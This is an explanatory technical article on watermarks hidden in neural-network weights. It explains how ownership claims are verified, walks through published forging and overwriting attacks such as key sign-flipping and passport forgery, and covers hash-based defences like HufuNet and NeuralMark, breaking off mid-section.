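# Forging and overwriting attacks on watermarks in neural-network weights, and hash-based defences

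## What is a watermark in a model's weights, and how is it attacked?

A parameter watermark is a string of bits that the owner of a neural network hides in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. The owner keeps a secret key, uses it to read the bits from the weights of a suspected copy, and offers a match as evidence that the copy descends from their model. Researchers have worked on such watermarks since 2017, mainly to protect against theft and unlicensed reuse.

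Forging and overwriting both target the evidence of ownership. In forging, an attacker invents a key and a watermark that pass the test without changing the model's weights. In overwriting, an attacker trains a second watermark into the model until the owner's key no longer recovers the first. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) proposes stopping both with a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns any input into a random-looking string. Its scheme, NeuralMark, uses the hash to link the key, the watermark and the choice of weights that carry it.

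### Owners, accusers and verifiers

A large network takes data, hardware and skilled people to train, but anyone with access to its weights can copy them as files. Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) argued that a company's competitive advantage lies more in the weights than in the architecture, because the same architecture can perform quite differently when trained on different data. They called trained models intellectual property but left aside whether copyright law covers them.

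An owner can embed a different watermark in each customer's copy of a model and trace a leak to its source. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first parameter watermark, suggested this use. A fingerprint, which is a trait the model has anyway, can help identify the model, but *SEAL* (2025) points out that it cannot distinguish a legitimate deployment from a stolen copy.

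*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) separates static watermarks, which are read directly from the weights, from dynamic ones, which appear in the network's behaviour on special inputs. Parameter watermarks are static, so checking them requires access to the weights ("white-box" access). Most commercial language models are offered through an interface that returns only outputs, and if a thief runs a stolen model that way, the owner cannot read the watermark. The method therefore suits leaked or redistributed weight files, or disputes in which an arbiter can inspect the suspect model. *HDMark* (2026), a recent scheme for a different type of classifier, assumes an arbiter with this access.

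A dispute over a watermarked model has three parties. The owner trained the model and holds the watermark key. The adversary has a copy of the model and wants to use it or claim ownership of it. The verifier uses the key to try to extract the watermark from the suspect weights, then decides the dispute. In *FreeMark* (2024), for instance, the verifier is a trusted third party that stores the secret keys from the start and runs the extraction.

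In a dispute over a model, either the accuser or the suspect may be lying, and the verifier does not know in advance which. A suspect who stole the model may try to remove the owner's watermark, typically by overwriting it. A dishonest accuser may forge a watermark, as may a thief who answers the owner's claim with a counterclaim. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that most of the literature treated the suspect as the adversary, and showed that under common schemes a dishonest accuser can also win a claim against a model that nobody stole.

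### The Uchida scheme

A network can carry a hidden watermark because it has far more weights than its task needs. Many settings of the weights perform about equally well, so the owner can steer training towards one that also encodes the watermark.

Uchida and colleagues worked with a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks. Such a layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The owner first averages the weights across the filters, position by position, so that the result does not depend on the filters' order. Otherwise, an attacker could interfere with the watermark by shuffling the filters and adjusting the next layer to match, which leaves the network's output unchanged. In the paper's main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights each, so averaging reduced 36,864 weights to a vector $w$ of 576 numbers.

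Next comes the secret key $K$, a matrix with one row for each entry of $w$ and one column for each bit of the watermark. In the variant that worked best, the owner draws every entry of $K$ at random from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying $w$ by $K$ gives one number per bit, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes each of these into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde{b} = \sigma(wK)$$

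Any value above 0.5 counts as a 1, and any other value counts as a 0. Since $\sigma(x)$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $x$ is positive, the bit depends only on the sign of the weighted sum. The sigmoid is there because training needs a smooth function.

To write a chosen watermark $b$ of $n$ bits into the weights, the owner trains the network on a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda \mathcal{L}_e, \qquad \mathcal{L}_e = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[b_j \ln \tilde{b}_j + (1-b_j)\ln(1-\tilde{b}_j)\right]$$

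The task loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ measures the network's errors on its main job, such as classifying images. The watermark loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ (binary cross-entropy) is small when every extracted value is close to its intended bit. The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the watermark loss counts relative to the task loss; Uchida and colleagues used 0.01. Training adjusts the weights while $K$ stays fixed, whereas an ordinary classifier of this form would take $w$ as input and learn $K$.

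For a two-bit example, suppose a layer has two filters with three weights each, (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3, 0.1). Their average is $w$ = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2). The key has two columns, (1, −1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1, 1).

- First bit: 0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ ≈ 0.67, so the bit is 1.
- Second bit: 0.4 × (−0.5) + (−0.2) × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, and $\sigma(-0.2)$ ≈ 0.45, so the bit is 0.

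The watermark extracted from the layer is currently "10". If the owner wants "11", the watermark loss is −ln 0.67 − ln 0.45 ≈ 1.20, and most of it comes from the wrong second bit. The direction that lowers this loss fastest is the sum of the key columns, each multiplied by the gap between the wanted bit and the extracted value. Here that is 0.33 times the first column plus 0.55 times the second. Adding half of this sum to $w$ moves it to about (0.43, −0.09, 0.56). The two sums used to extract the bits are now about 0.80 and 0.25, both positive, so the extracted watermark is "11". In real training, the task loss also affects each update to these weights, and the process repeats over many thousands of small steps.

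The change is large with only three weights, but hard to notice when spread across 576 averages of 64 weights each. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% for the same network without a watermark, and the random key left the distribution of the weights looking unchanged. Keys that tied each bit to a single weight, or to the difference of two, gave slightly higher test errors (8.21% and 8.37%) and visibly distorted the weights, which could alert an attacker to the watermark.

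The joint training is essential. When the team instead adjusted a finished network's weights towards the watermark without regard to the task, a small adjustment left 32% of the bits wrong, and one large enough to get every bit right raised the test error to 10.57%. The watermark's length is also limited. Uchida and colleagues advised using fewer bits than there are averaged weights. That looks somewhat cautious, since Li and colleagues report extracting 1,024 bits without error from the same 576 averaged weights, though 28% of the bits were wrong at 2,048.

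Yao and colleagues call this scheme VanillaMark and use it as their baseline. *LineageMark* (2026), which marks a model once for each contributor in a chain of derived models, still uses VanillaMark's core method of encoding each bit in a sum of weights with coefficients that come from a key.

### Detection rate and threshold

Ordinary reuse of a model disturbs its weights, so a verifier cannot insist on a perfect match. The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of extracted bits that agree with the claimed watermark:

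$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[b_i = T(\tilde{b}_i)\right]$$

Here $T$ turns each extracted value into a 0 or a 1, and the bracket is 1 when the bits agree and 0 when they disagree. Older papers report the bit error rate instead, which is $1-\rho$. In the two-bit example, the detection rate for the claim "11" was 50% before the training step and 100% after it.

In a model without the watermark, each extracted bit matches the watermark by chance about half the time, so a detection rate near 50% means no watermark is present. Uchida and colleagues measured a bit error rate of 53.1% on their network before embedding, which is a detection rate of 46.9%. For the same reason, Nagai and colleagues treat an error rate close to 50% after an attack as complete erasure of the watermark.

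The verifier accepts a claim when the detection rate reaches a threshold between the rate expected by chance and 100%. For 256-bit watermarks, Yao and colleagues set the threshold at 88.29% in the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, so at least 227 bits must match. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, chance would produce 128 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold of 227 is more than twelve standard deviations above that average, so chance alone would almost never reach it.

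A threshold this strict guards against false claims, but it also makes overwriting easier, because the attacker does not need to push the detection rate all the way down to 50%. Suppose an attack leaves 205 of the 256 bits intact, a rate of 80%. That is still overwhelming statistical evidence, more than nine standard deviations above chance, but the owner's claim fails because the rate is below the threshold.

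The coin-toss arithmetic also assumes that the key is independent of the model's responses, so it does not apply to a claimant who picks the key after looking at the model. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026), which describes a watermark for a class of generative models, relies on the same assumption. It proves that a fixed claim of $L$ bits matches a clean model completely with probability $2^{-L}$, but only for a random key that is independent of that model's responses and whose distribution treats all messages alike.

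### Hash functions

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called the digest. The *SHA-3 Standard* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several hash functions and some close relatives whose output length the user can choose. NeuralMark uses one of these relatives, SHAKE256. Three properties matter for watermarks.

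Hashing is one-way, which means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest. Cryptographers call this "preimage resistance". NIST rates SHAKE256 with a 256-bit output at 256 bits of preimage resistance, so an attacker would need on the order of $2^{256}$ attempts to find such an input.

Hash functions of this type are also collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than digests, but finding one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts at the same output length. The figure is lower because the searcher can choose both inputs freely, and any matching pair will do.

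The third property is the avalanche effect, in which changing even one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the output, with no visible pattern. In the Uchida scheme, by contrast, a small change to $K$ shifts the sums $wK$ slightly and predictably, so an attacker can adjust $K$ step by step towards a desired result. This gradual search doesn't work on a digest. The avalanche effect also means that an owner who hashes a key matrix has to store it exactly, since rounding the entries produces an unrelated digest.

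A hash function is not secret, so anyone can run it on as many made-up keys as they like. Its strengths also don't automatically carry over to systems that use it; NIST warns that conforming to the standard does not guarantee a secure implementation. Whether a hash helps protect a watermark depends on what goes into the hash and what the verifier checks.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Cryptographers judge a system by Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that security must rest on the choice of the key alone, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's shorter version was "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces the rule to August Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military cryptography in 1883, when the practical problem was keeping telegraph messages secure.

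Work on model watermarks largely follows Kerckhoffs's rule. The paper on flow matching models makes the embedding and decoding algorithms public and keeps only the key secret, and Li and colleagues define security against an attacker who knows some or all of the method. Researchers agree less on which details belong to the system and which to the key. Nagai and colleagues wanted the watermark's location to be secret too, although they conceded that an attacker could get around this by marking many or all layers. Petitcolas draws a broader lesson from Kerckhoffs: every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Watermark keys are hard to replace because, once a model is released, its owner cannot change the key in the copies that other people hold.

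Yao and colleagues do give away the location. Their threat model, the list of what an attacker can do and what counts as winning, looks like this for the two main attacks:

| | Forging | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | The marked model, the position of the marked layer, the original training data, limited computing power | The same |
| What the attacker may change | Only the key and watermark they present; the weights stay frozen | The weights, through further training |
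| What counts as success | The invented key and watermark pass verification on the unchanged model | The owner's watermark is gone, the attacker's is in place, and the model keeps its performance |

They also consider fine-tuning (further training without any watermark) and pruning (setting weights to zero). The Uchida scheme already resists both fairly well. In the original tests, all 256 bits survived fine-tuning, and they also survived pruning of 65% of the layer's weights.

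The attacker is assumed to have limited computing power, because an attacker who could train a model from scratch would have no need to steal one. This is reasonable, but the limit is fairly loose. In the overwriting experiments, the attacker gets 100 passes over the training data, half as many as the owner used to train the network. The limit barely restricts forging, because the network stays frozen and the attacker only has to find a suitable matrix, which contains about 147,000 numbers for 256 bits and 576 averaged weights.

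Yao and colleagues count an overwriting attack as a failure if the owner's watermark survives, even if the attacker's has been inserted. They argue that only the owner can then produce a version of the model with a single watermark. How far a verifier should rely on that argument depends on evidence from outside the weights. The criterion also doesn't specify how much accuracy the attacker may sacrifice, so deciding whether a damaged model counts as a failed attack takes some judgement. In their experiments, a watermark counts as removed when its detection rate falls below the threshold.

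The conference version of the paper also states that the verifier is fully trusted. The Uchida scheme depends on this trust because it uses the same matrix to embed the watermark and to read it. If the verifier leaked the matrix, whoever received it could train the watermark out of the model or into a different one. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which hides the watermark in a network's responses to chosen inputs, instead uses a private key for marking and a public key for verification.

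That paper also shows how an older definition can fail to rule out forgery. The definition, "non-trivial ownership", requires that an attacker who knows the algorithm cannot prepare keys in advance to claim models they have never seen. *RIGA* (2019) applies this to watermarks in weights by requiring that no key yield a predictable message on every network. But the forger in the table has seen the model, and can win a dispute over it with a key that fits this network and fails on all others. A scheme can therefore satisfy the definition and still be open to forging. *VertMark* (2026) adds a stricter requirement, that the watermark be bound uniquely to the owner's identity and secret key. The Uchida scheme has no such binding. A claimant may present any matrix as the key and any string as the watermark, and the verifier checks only whether the key turns the weights into the watermark.

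## How can ownership be forged without changing the weights?

The Uchida scheme reads bit $j$ from the sign of the sum $wK_j$, where $w$ is the vector of averaged carrier weights and $K_j$ is the key's column for that bit. A forger who can't change $w$ can still choose $K_j$ freely, because the scheme doesn't restrict it. In Uchida and colleagues' main experiment, each column holds 576 numbers, and half of all possible columns give the sum the right sign. So for any watermark, and any model whose averaged carrier weights are not all zero, there are vast numbers of keys with a detection rate of 100%, even if the model was never watermarked.

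### Solving for the key

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed how to find such a key. They call forging an "ambiguity attack", a term from image watermarking, because it leaves the verifier with two claims that look equally good. They picked a random 256-bit watermark, froze the network, and ran the owner's embedding procedure with the roles reversed. The watermark loss stayed the same, but gradient descent now adjusted the key instead of the weights. For one column, a step of size $\eta$ is

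$$K_j \leftarrow K_j + \eta\,(b_j - \tilde{b}_j)\,w^\top$$

Each step adds a multiple of the carrier weights to the column, which changes the sum $wK_j$ by $\eta(b_j - \tilde{b}_j)\lVert w\rVert^2$. That change always has the sign the attacker wants, so the search can't get stuck.

The task loss doesn't depend on the key, so it drops out and the attacker needs no training data. The search took about 50 iterations and 50 seconds, 2.5% of the time needed to train the network. All 256 forged bits matched, and the entries of the forged key had almost the same distribution as those of the real one. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the network for two other image datasets, both the real and the forged watermark still had detection rates of 100%.

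### Flipping signs

The attacker does not need gradient descent. They can draw a random key, check which bits it yields, and negate every column that yields a wrong bit. Since $w(-K_j) = -(wK_j)$, negating a column flips its bit and leaves the others unchanged.

In the earlier example, the three-weight layer had $w$ of about (0.43, −0.09, 0.56) after the owner's training step, and the owner's key gave "11". An attacker who wants to claim "01" draws the columns (0.5, 1, −1) and (−1, 0.5, 0.2).

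- First bit: 0.43 × 0.5 + (−0.09) × 1 + 0.56 × (−1) = −0.435, so the bit is 0, as wanted.
- Second bit: 0.43 × (−1) + (−0.09) × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.2 = −0.363, so the bit is 0, but the attacker wants a 1. The flipped column (1, −0.5, −0.2) gives +0.363, and the bit becomes 1.

The forged key can now be used to extract "01" from the unchanged weights, and the owner's key still extracts "11", both with a detection rate of 100%. Gradient descent with a step size of 2 would have corrected the second column in one step, moving it to about (−0.49, 0.39, 0.86) and the sum to about 0.23.

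For a 256-bit watermark, the attacker has to flip about 128 columns, and most of the computation is a single vector-matrix multiplication. The key alone doesn't reveal the forgery. A normal distribution is symmetric, so a flipped column is exactly as likely as the original, and if the attacker picks the watermark at random, the forged key has the same distribution as a genuine one.

A verifier could look at the size of the sums as well as their signs. Training pushes an honest owner's sums away from zero, whereas a random column may leave its sum close to it. Fan and colleagues did find that the sums from their forged key had a different distribution from the real ones. But an attacker who expects this test can give each sum any value $t$ by replacing $K_j$ with

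$$K_j + \frac{t - wK_j}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w^\top$$

If the verifier accepts any string as a watermark, the attacker doesn't need the flipping. The attacker can draw a random key, read off the bits it yields, and declare them to be the watermark. Flipping is needed only when the string must be meaningful, such as a company's name in binary.

Letting an attacker choose which weights carry the watermark is just as dangerous as letting them choose the key. Yao and colleagues give the example of a key that is an identity matrix, so that each bit is the sign of one weight. The attacker then picks weights whose signs match the bits they want to claim.

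### What a perfect match proves

The threshold is based on coin-toss odds, which don't apply to a forger. A claimant who chose the key after seeing the weights is certain to get a perfect match, whether they trained the model or stole it. A detection rate of 100% is no evidence of ownership unless something else shows that the key was chosen before the claimant saw the weights. A higher threshold doesn't help, and a longer watermark only requires the forger to make more flips.

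The owner also cannot win by producing a copy with only their own watermark, because a forged key extracts the thief's watermark from that copy just as well as from the stolen one. Yao and colleagues suggest this defence for failed overwriting attacks. Timestamps could settle the dispute by proving that the owner's key is older.

### VoteMark and GreedyMark

Two later schemes changed different parts of this design. VoteMark is Yao and colleagues' name for a method from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*. The verifier makes $R$ copies of the suspect model, adds fresh random noise $\mu_r$ to the weights of each, extracts the watermark from every copy, and settles each bit by majority vote:

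$$\hat{b}_j = \text{majority of } T\big(\sigma((w+\mu_r)K_j)\big), \quad r = 1,\dots,R$$

To make the watermark harder to remove, the owner can average the watermark loss over several noisy copies of the weights during training. A thief who wants to keep the model accurate will change the weights only just enough to break the watermark, so slightly different weights should still give the right bits. Li and colleagues tested a variant that adds the noise to the key instead, with 100 rounds of voting. They estimated that, to protect a 1,024-bit identity in altered copies that perform up to 3% worse, an owner using the Uchida scheme must embed about 3,600 bits without voting and about 1,800 with it.

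None of this restricts the key. The noise pushes a sum up as often as down, so over many rounds the vote tends towards the sign of $wK_j$, which the attacker controls. If a sum is so close to zero that the vote might give the wrong sign, the attacker can add a multiple of $w$ to the column $K_j$, as before. Yao and colleagues forged VoteMark keys with complete success.

The key in Li and colleagues' paper also includes a bias, a number added to each sum before the sigmoid. A claimant who can choose the bias freely can make it large enough to fix the bit whatever the weights are. The paper describes the key as pseudorandom and cites earlier work in which pseudorandomness helps prevent forging. But that protection works only if the verifier checks how the claimant generated the key, and in the verification procedure the verifier simply uses the key the claimant submits.

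GreedyMark, from *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals* (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021), uses no key. The owner greedily selects a few weights that matter most to the model and embeds the watermark through values derived from them, called residuals. The verifier needs no outside data to read the watermark. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for an adversary to cast doubt on ownership with a counterfeit. Their reasoning seems sound if the weights are frozen, because the forger has no key to adjust and the model and extraction procedure together determine a single string.

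The experimental support is thin, though. Yao and colleagues only checked ten random watermarks against the model, and these matched about half the bits, as expected by chance. Instead of guessing, a real attacker who knows the extraction procedure can read the owner's string and present it as their own, or run the procedure on an unmarked model and claim whatever comes out. So a scheme without a key needs a string that identifies its owner, such as a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check.

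### Passports

Fan and colleagues give a more general explanation for forging. They argue that if a model performs equally well whatever key the claimant presents, an attacker can always construct a key that passes. Their proof describes how to search for such a key but doesn't show that the search must succeed. For the Uchida scheme, however, sign flipping guarantees a key that passes. To prevent forging, they made the model's accuracy depend on a secret input, which they call a passport.

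Most image networks contain normalisation layers, which multiply each channel of a convolutional layer's output by a scale factor $\gamma$ and then add a shift $\beta$. Normally, training learns these numbers and the model file stores them. In a passport layer, the network computes them from the passport $P$ and the layer's own filters $W$:

$$O = \gamma X + \beta, \qquad \gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta)$$

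Here $X$ is the layer's output before scaling, $*$ is convolution, and Avg takes the mean over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. With the wrong passport, the factors are wrong and the network malfunctions. In the experiments, the owner made passports by feeding 20 chosen images through a trained network and, for each layer, using the network's internal responses to one randomly picked image.

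The signs of the scale factors also carry a signature of ones and minus ones, $b_i$. During training, a further loss penalises any factor that has the wrong sign or is too close to zero:

$$R = \sum_i \max(\gamma_0 - \gamma_i b_i,\ 0), \qquad \gamma_0 = 0.1$$

A layer with 256 channels can hold 256 bits, or 32 characters of text. A claimant must present a passport that gives the right signature and keeps the model accurate.

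Fan and colleagues claim that this makes the scheme "non-invertible", meaning that no forgery exists, but their proposition assumes that every forged passport lowers accuracy by more than a set tolerance. The conclusion then follows from the definition, and the assumption itself has to be tested by experiment. In their tests on CIFAR-10, random passports reduced the accuracy of two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. An attacker with all the training data, who froze the weights and optimised the factors, reached at most 84% on AlexNet and 70% on ResNet-18, compared with about 91% and 95% for the genuine passports. They used these results to set the tolerance at 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18.

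They attributed the result to the behaviour of the scale factors' signs. As a scale factor approaches zero, its channel's output nearly vanishes, and they argued that the gradient needed to change the factor's sign nearly vanishes too. They had not seen a counterexample but left a proof for later.

Passports also make each prediction take about 10% longer if the owner ships them with the model. If the owner keeps them private, the network has to learn to work both with and without them, which more than doubled the training time. The design also fails with batch normalisation, the most common kind of normalisation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, found that ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fell from 76.6% to 1.9% when they combined passports with batch normalisation. Their own version puts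 the passport in a separate branch with its own statistics. The owner keeps this branch and adds it back only for verification. This version reached 74.4%, and they too reported that it withstood ambiguity attacks.

### The 2023 attack on passports

In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) first checked whether substitute passports exist. They took a ResNet-18 with one passport layer of 64 scale factors, initialised the factors with different combinations of signs, and retrained on the full training data. Accuracy returned to nearly the original 94.7%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. Many sets of factors therefore work, and the difficulty is finding one with little data.

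Their attacker has the whole model except the passport. The missing scale factors show which layers are passport layers. The attacker puts ordinary normalisation layers there, with every $\gamma$ set to 1 and every $\beta$ to 0, and inserts a small trainable block after the scale factors. In the more successful design, the block is a two-layer network that takes in all of a layer's scale factors together:

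$$\gamma'' = W_2^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W_1^\top\gamma + c_1) + c_2 + \gamma$$

LeakyReLU is a non-linear function that shrinks negative inputs, and the final $+\,\gamma$ adds the original factors to the result. The attacker then trains $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the block on the ordinary task loss, with the rest of the model frozen.

The block gives the signs another way to flip. In direct training, each factor has to cross zero on its own in small steps. With the block, the network uses $\gamma''$, which can change sign without $\gamma$ changing, and adjusting one hidden unit moves many factors at once. An alternative design with a separate block for each factor did worse, especially with many passport layers. Because the block's input is the same for every image, the block adds nothing to what the final model can do, and after training the attacker can compute $\gamma''$ once, store it, and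 discard the block.

With 10% of the training data, the attack gave these results:

| Dataset and network | Passport layers | Accuracy with the owner's passport | Accuracy after the attack | Signature bits that differ from the owner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 5 | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80.30% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 94.89% | 94.94% | 25.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30% | 92.87% | 38.55% |
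| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81% | 92.11% | 46.79% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-18 | 10 | 55.43% | 47.85% | Not reported |

The block helps most when data is scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 2% of the training data, training the factors directly gave 53.91% accuracy. Adding the block raised this to 70.12%, compared with 75.05% for the genuine passport. The attacker doesn't need the owner's images. With 4,000 similar images that the owner had not used, the attack reached 90.07% accuracy on a ResNet-18, compared with 93.12% originally.

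Chen and colleagues say the attack needs less than 10% of the data and lowers accuracy by less than 2%. This somewhat understates the loss. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points for ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers and by 7.6 points on Caltech-256, a harder set of images. With about 5% of the data, it fell by around 3 points on both networks they tested. But the forger only has to stay within the verifier's tolerance, and every result in the table would pass the limits that Fan and colleagues had set, 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18.

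A better reason for caution is that the attack doesn't steer the signs towards a chosen message, so a verifier who insists on readable text would probably reject the resulting signature. Another is that the attack produces scale factors, whereas a strict verifier would ask for a passport that generates them. In most layers, finding such a passport looks easy, because $\gamma$ depends linearly on the passport $P$. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 scale factors, which depend on 2,304 averages of passport values, so the forger has 256 linear equations in 2,304 unknowns. In ResNet-18's first layer, however, the 64 scale factors depend on only 27 averages, so an exact solution will not usually exist.

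The same arithmetic might let a forger attack Fan and colleagues' private passports without any training. In that scheme, the released model already contains a working set of ordinary factors, and the forger could try to solve for a passport that reproduces them. Neither paper tests this.

Chen and colleagues also adapted their blocks to three other watermarks: the Uchida scheme, GreedyMark, and DeepSigns, which hides its bits in the network's internal responses to inputs. With 10% of the data, they embedded a new signature of their choice in each, with a detection rate of 100% and an accuracy loss of at most 0.61 points. The attacker retrained the weights that carry the watermark, so the attack is closer to overwriting and doesn't show that GreedyMark is open to forging in the sense used here.

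They propose two remedies but test neither. One is to place the passport layers at random locations that depend on a secret key. Since their attack finds these layers by looking for missing factors, this would help only if the absence of those factors were also hidden in the released model. The other is to embed the signature in the activations, the values that pass between layers. These must stay within a certain range for the next layer to work, and if that range were unique to each signature, a forged signature might fail. Others have instead tied the passport to the signature with a hash, so that a forger cannot choose the two independently.

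## How does a hash choose which weights carry the watermark?

The Uchida scheme reads every bit from the same averaged weights of one layer, so an attacker who finds the layer has found the whole watermark. Several later schemes scatter the watermark over positions that only the owner knows. Scattering makes the watermark harder to destroy, but a forger can then freely choose the positions too. NeuralMark removes this choice by computing the positions from a hash of the key.

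### Secret positions before NeuralMark

Feng and Zhang (2020), in *Watermarking Neural Network with Compensation Mechanism*, used a secret key to select the carrier weights pseudo-randomly, so the positions look random but anyone with the key can regenerate them. Their method spreads the watermark over several layers, so pruning is less likely to remove it. It also alters the selected weights without changing their overall size in each layer. According to Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, this makes the positions harder to discover. Yao and colleagues credit the method with resisting overwriting but not forging. A forger can still pick a random key and claim whatever bits it yields.

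Random positions have another advantage, which *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) describes for its own keyed scheme. When someone later modifies the model, scattered weights are more likely to change independently, and the changes partly cancel out if each bit depends on many such weights.

WaterMAS, a scheme by De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024), in *WaterMAS*, hides a small picture. The owner samples weights at random from the whole model, one for each colour value in the picture, which comes to 3,072 weights for 32 × 32 pixels with three colours. Each colour value $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the owner sets its weight to

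$$w = \mu + 2\sigma(x - 0.5)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are here the mean and standard deviation of the model's weights. The new values all lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so they don't stand out. The owner then freezes them and trains the other weights so that even small changes to the frozen ones would harm the model. The secret key is the list of which weight holds which colour value. To check a claim, the verifier reads the weights in that order, reverses the formula, and compares the resulting picture with the owner's, by eye or by correlation.

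WaterMAS looks easy to forge because nothing restricts this list. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and for any picture a forger could find 3,072 weights that already have almost exactly the right values. The forged list would look as random as a real one. Changing the forger's weights would probably harm the model less than changing the owner's, but the detection procedure doesn't test for that. A tracing method from MPAI, a standards organisation, also uses a secret list of randomly selected positions as its key. In its fingerprinting version, the owner records the values already at those positions, and anyone with a copy of the model could do the same.

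In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) watermark language models to trace theft. They encode the time and place of a copy, such as the server that held it, in 128 bits, add an error-correcting code, and spread the coded bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a Qwen language model. To protect the watermark from later training, they compute the gradient on one batch of text and keep the watermark at right angles to it, so that training on similar text should barely disturb it. The watermark takes 0.1 seconds to compute and requires no retraining. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than 3% of the coded bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered all 128 original bits. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal.

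The scheme hides the positions of the watermarked weights but doesn't tie them to the 128 bits, so a forger could look for weights that match a message of their own. This weakness matters less when an owner wants to find out which server leaked the model than in a dispute before a verifier.

### HufuNet's keyed hash

Lv, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HufuNet*, made each position depend on what the owner stores there. They hide most of a second, much smaller neural network inside the model. The owner trains the small network to classify pictures of clothing from a public dataset, keeps its last layer secret, and scatters the rest through the model in blocks of 3 × 3 weights, called kernels. The position of kernel number $i$ is

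$$\text{position}_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{key},\ x_i \oplus i) \bmod N$$

HMAC is a hash function that mixes a secret key into its input, so nobody can compute the output without the key. Here $x_i$ is the bitwise XOR (⊕) of the kernel's nine weights, and $N$ is the number of kernels in the large model. If another kernel already occupies the position, the owner uses the next free position. The inserted kernels then stay frozen while the rest of the model trains.

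To prove ownership, the owner recomputes the positions from a stored copy of the small network, takes the kernels at those positions from the suspect model, and attaches the secret last layer. The claim succeeds if the reassembled network's accuracy on the test images is within 15% of the original 92.32%. The algorithms and test images are public, but the key and the small network are secret.

A forger may choose any key, but must then find kernels that already sit where the hash would put them. Lv and colleagues tried 100 random keys on a model with 1,024,192 kernels and never found more than three that fitted, whereas the small network needs 27,952. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance alone gives about one fit per key if the forger tries each kernel with a single number $i$. A forger who tries all 27,952 numbers with each kernel should find a fitting kernel for about 63%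 of the numbers. This takes about 29 billion hashes, which a graphics card can easily compute. The forger could then train a last layer to work with those kernels. Lv and colleagues don't report testing this attack.

Schemes that find weights by position also fail if an attacker shuffles the filters and adjusts the next layer to match. When Lv and colleagues did this to ResNet-18, the small network's accuracy fell from 92.32% to 13.71%. They restored the original order and the full accuracy by matching each filter to the most similar one in the owner's copy. Averaging protects the Uchida scheme only when the attacker shuffles the filters of the watermarked layer itself. Shuffling the previous layer's filters reorders the watermarked layer's inputs and therefore the averaged weights, so the key no longer lines up with them. NeuralMark doesn't average across filters, so either kind of shuffling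 would disrupt it, and its verification procedure has no step to restore the original order.

### From the key to the watermark

In NeuralMark, the owner starts by drawing a random key matrix $K$, as in the Uchida scheme, with $k$ rows and one column for each of the $n$ watermark bits. But whereas Uchida and colleagues let the owner choose the watermark, Yao and colleagues compute it from the key:

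$$b = H(K)$$

Here $H$ is SHAKE256, and the main experiments use 256 bits.

Because the watermark is now a digest, it can't spell out a company's name. An owner who wants a readable identity in the scheme can add a text $C$ to the input instead:

$$b = H(K \,\|\, C)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the two end to end. The verifier then needs the exact text as well as the key. Yao and colleagues left the text out of their experiments.

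### The hashed filter

The watermark also determines which weights carry it. The owner picks part of the model, such as one layer, and lists its weights in a single row, $w^{(0)}$. In each filtering round, the owner writes the watermark repeatedly along the row, drops any weights left over at the end, and keeps only those that line up with a 1:

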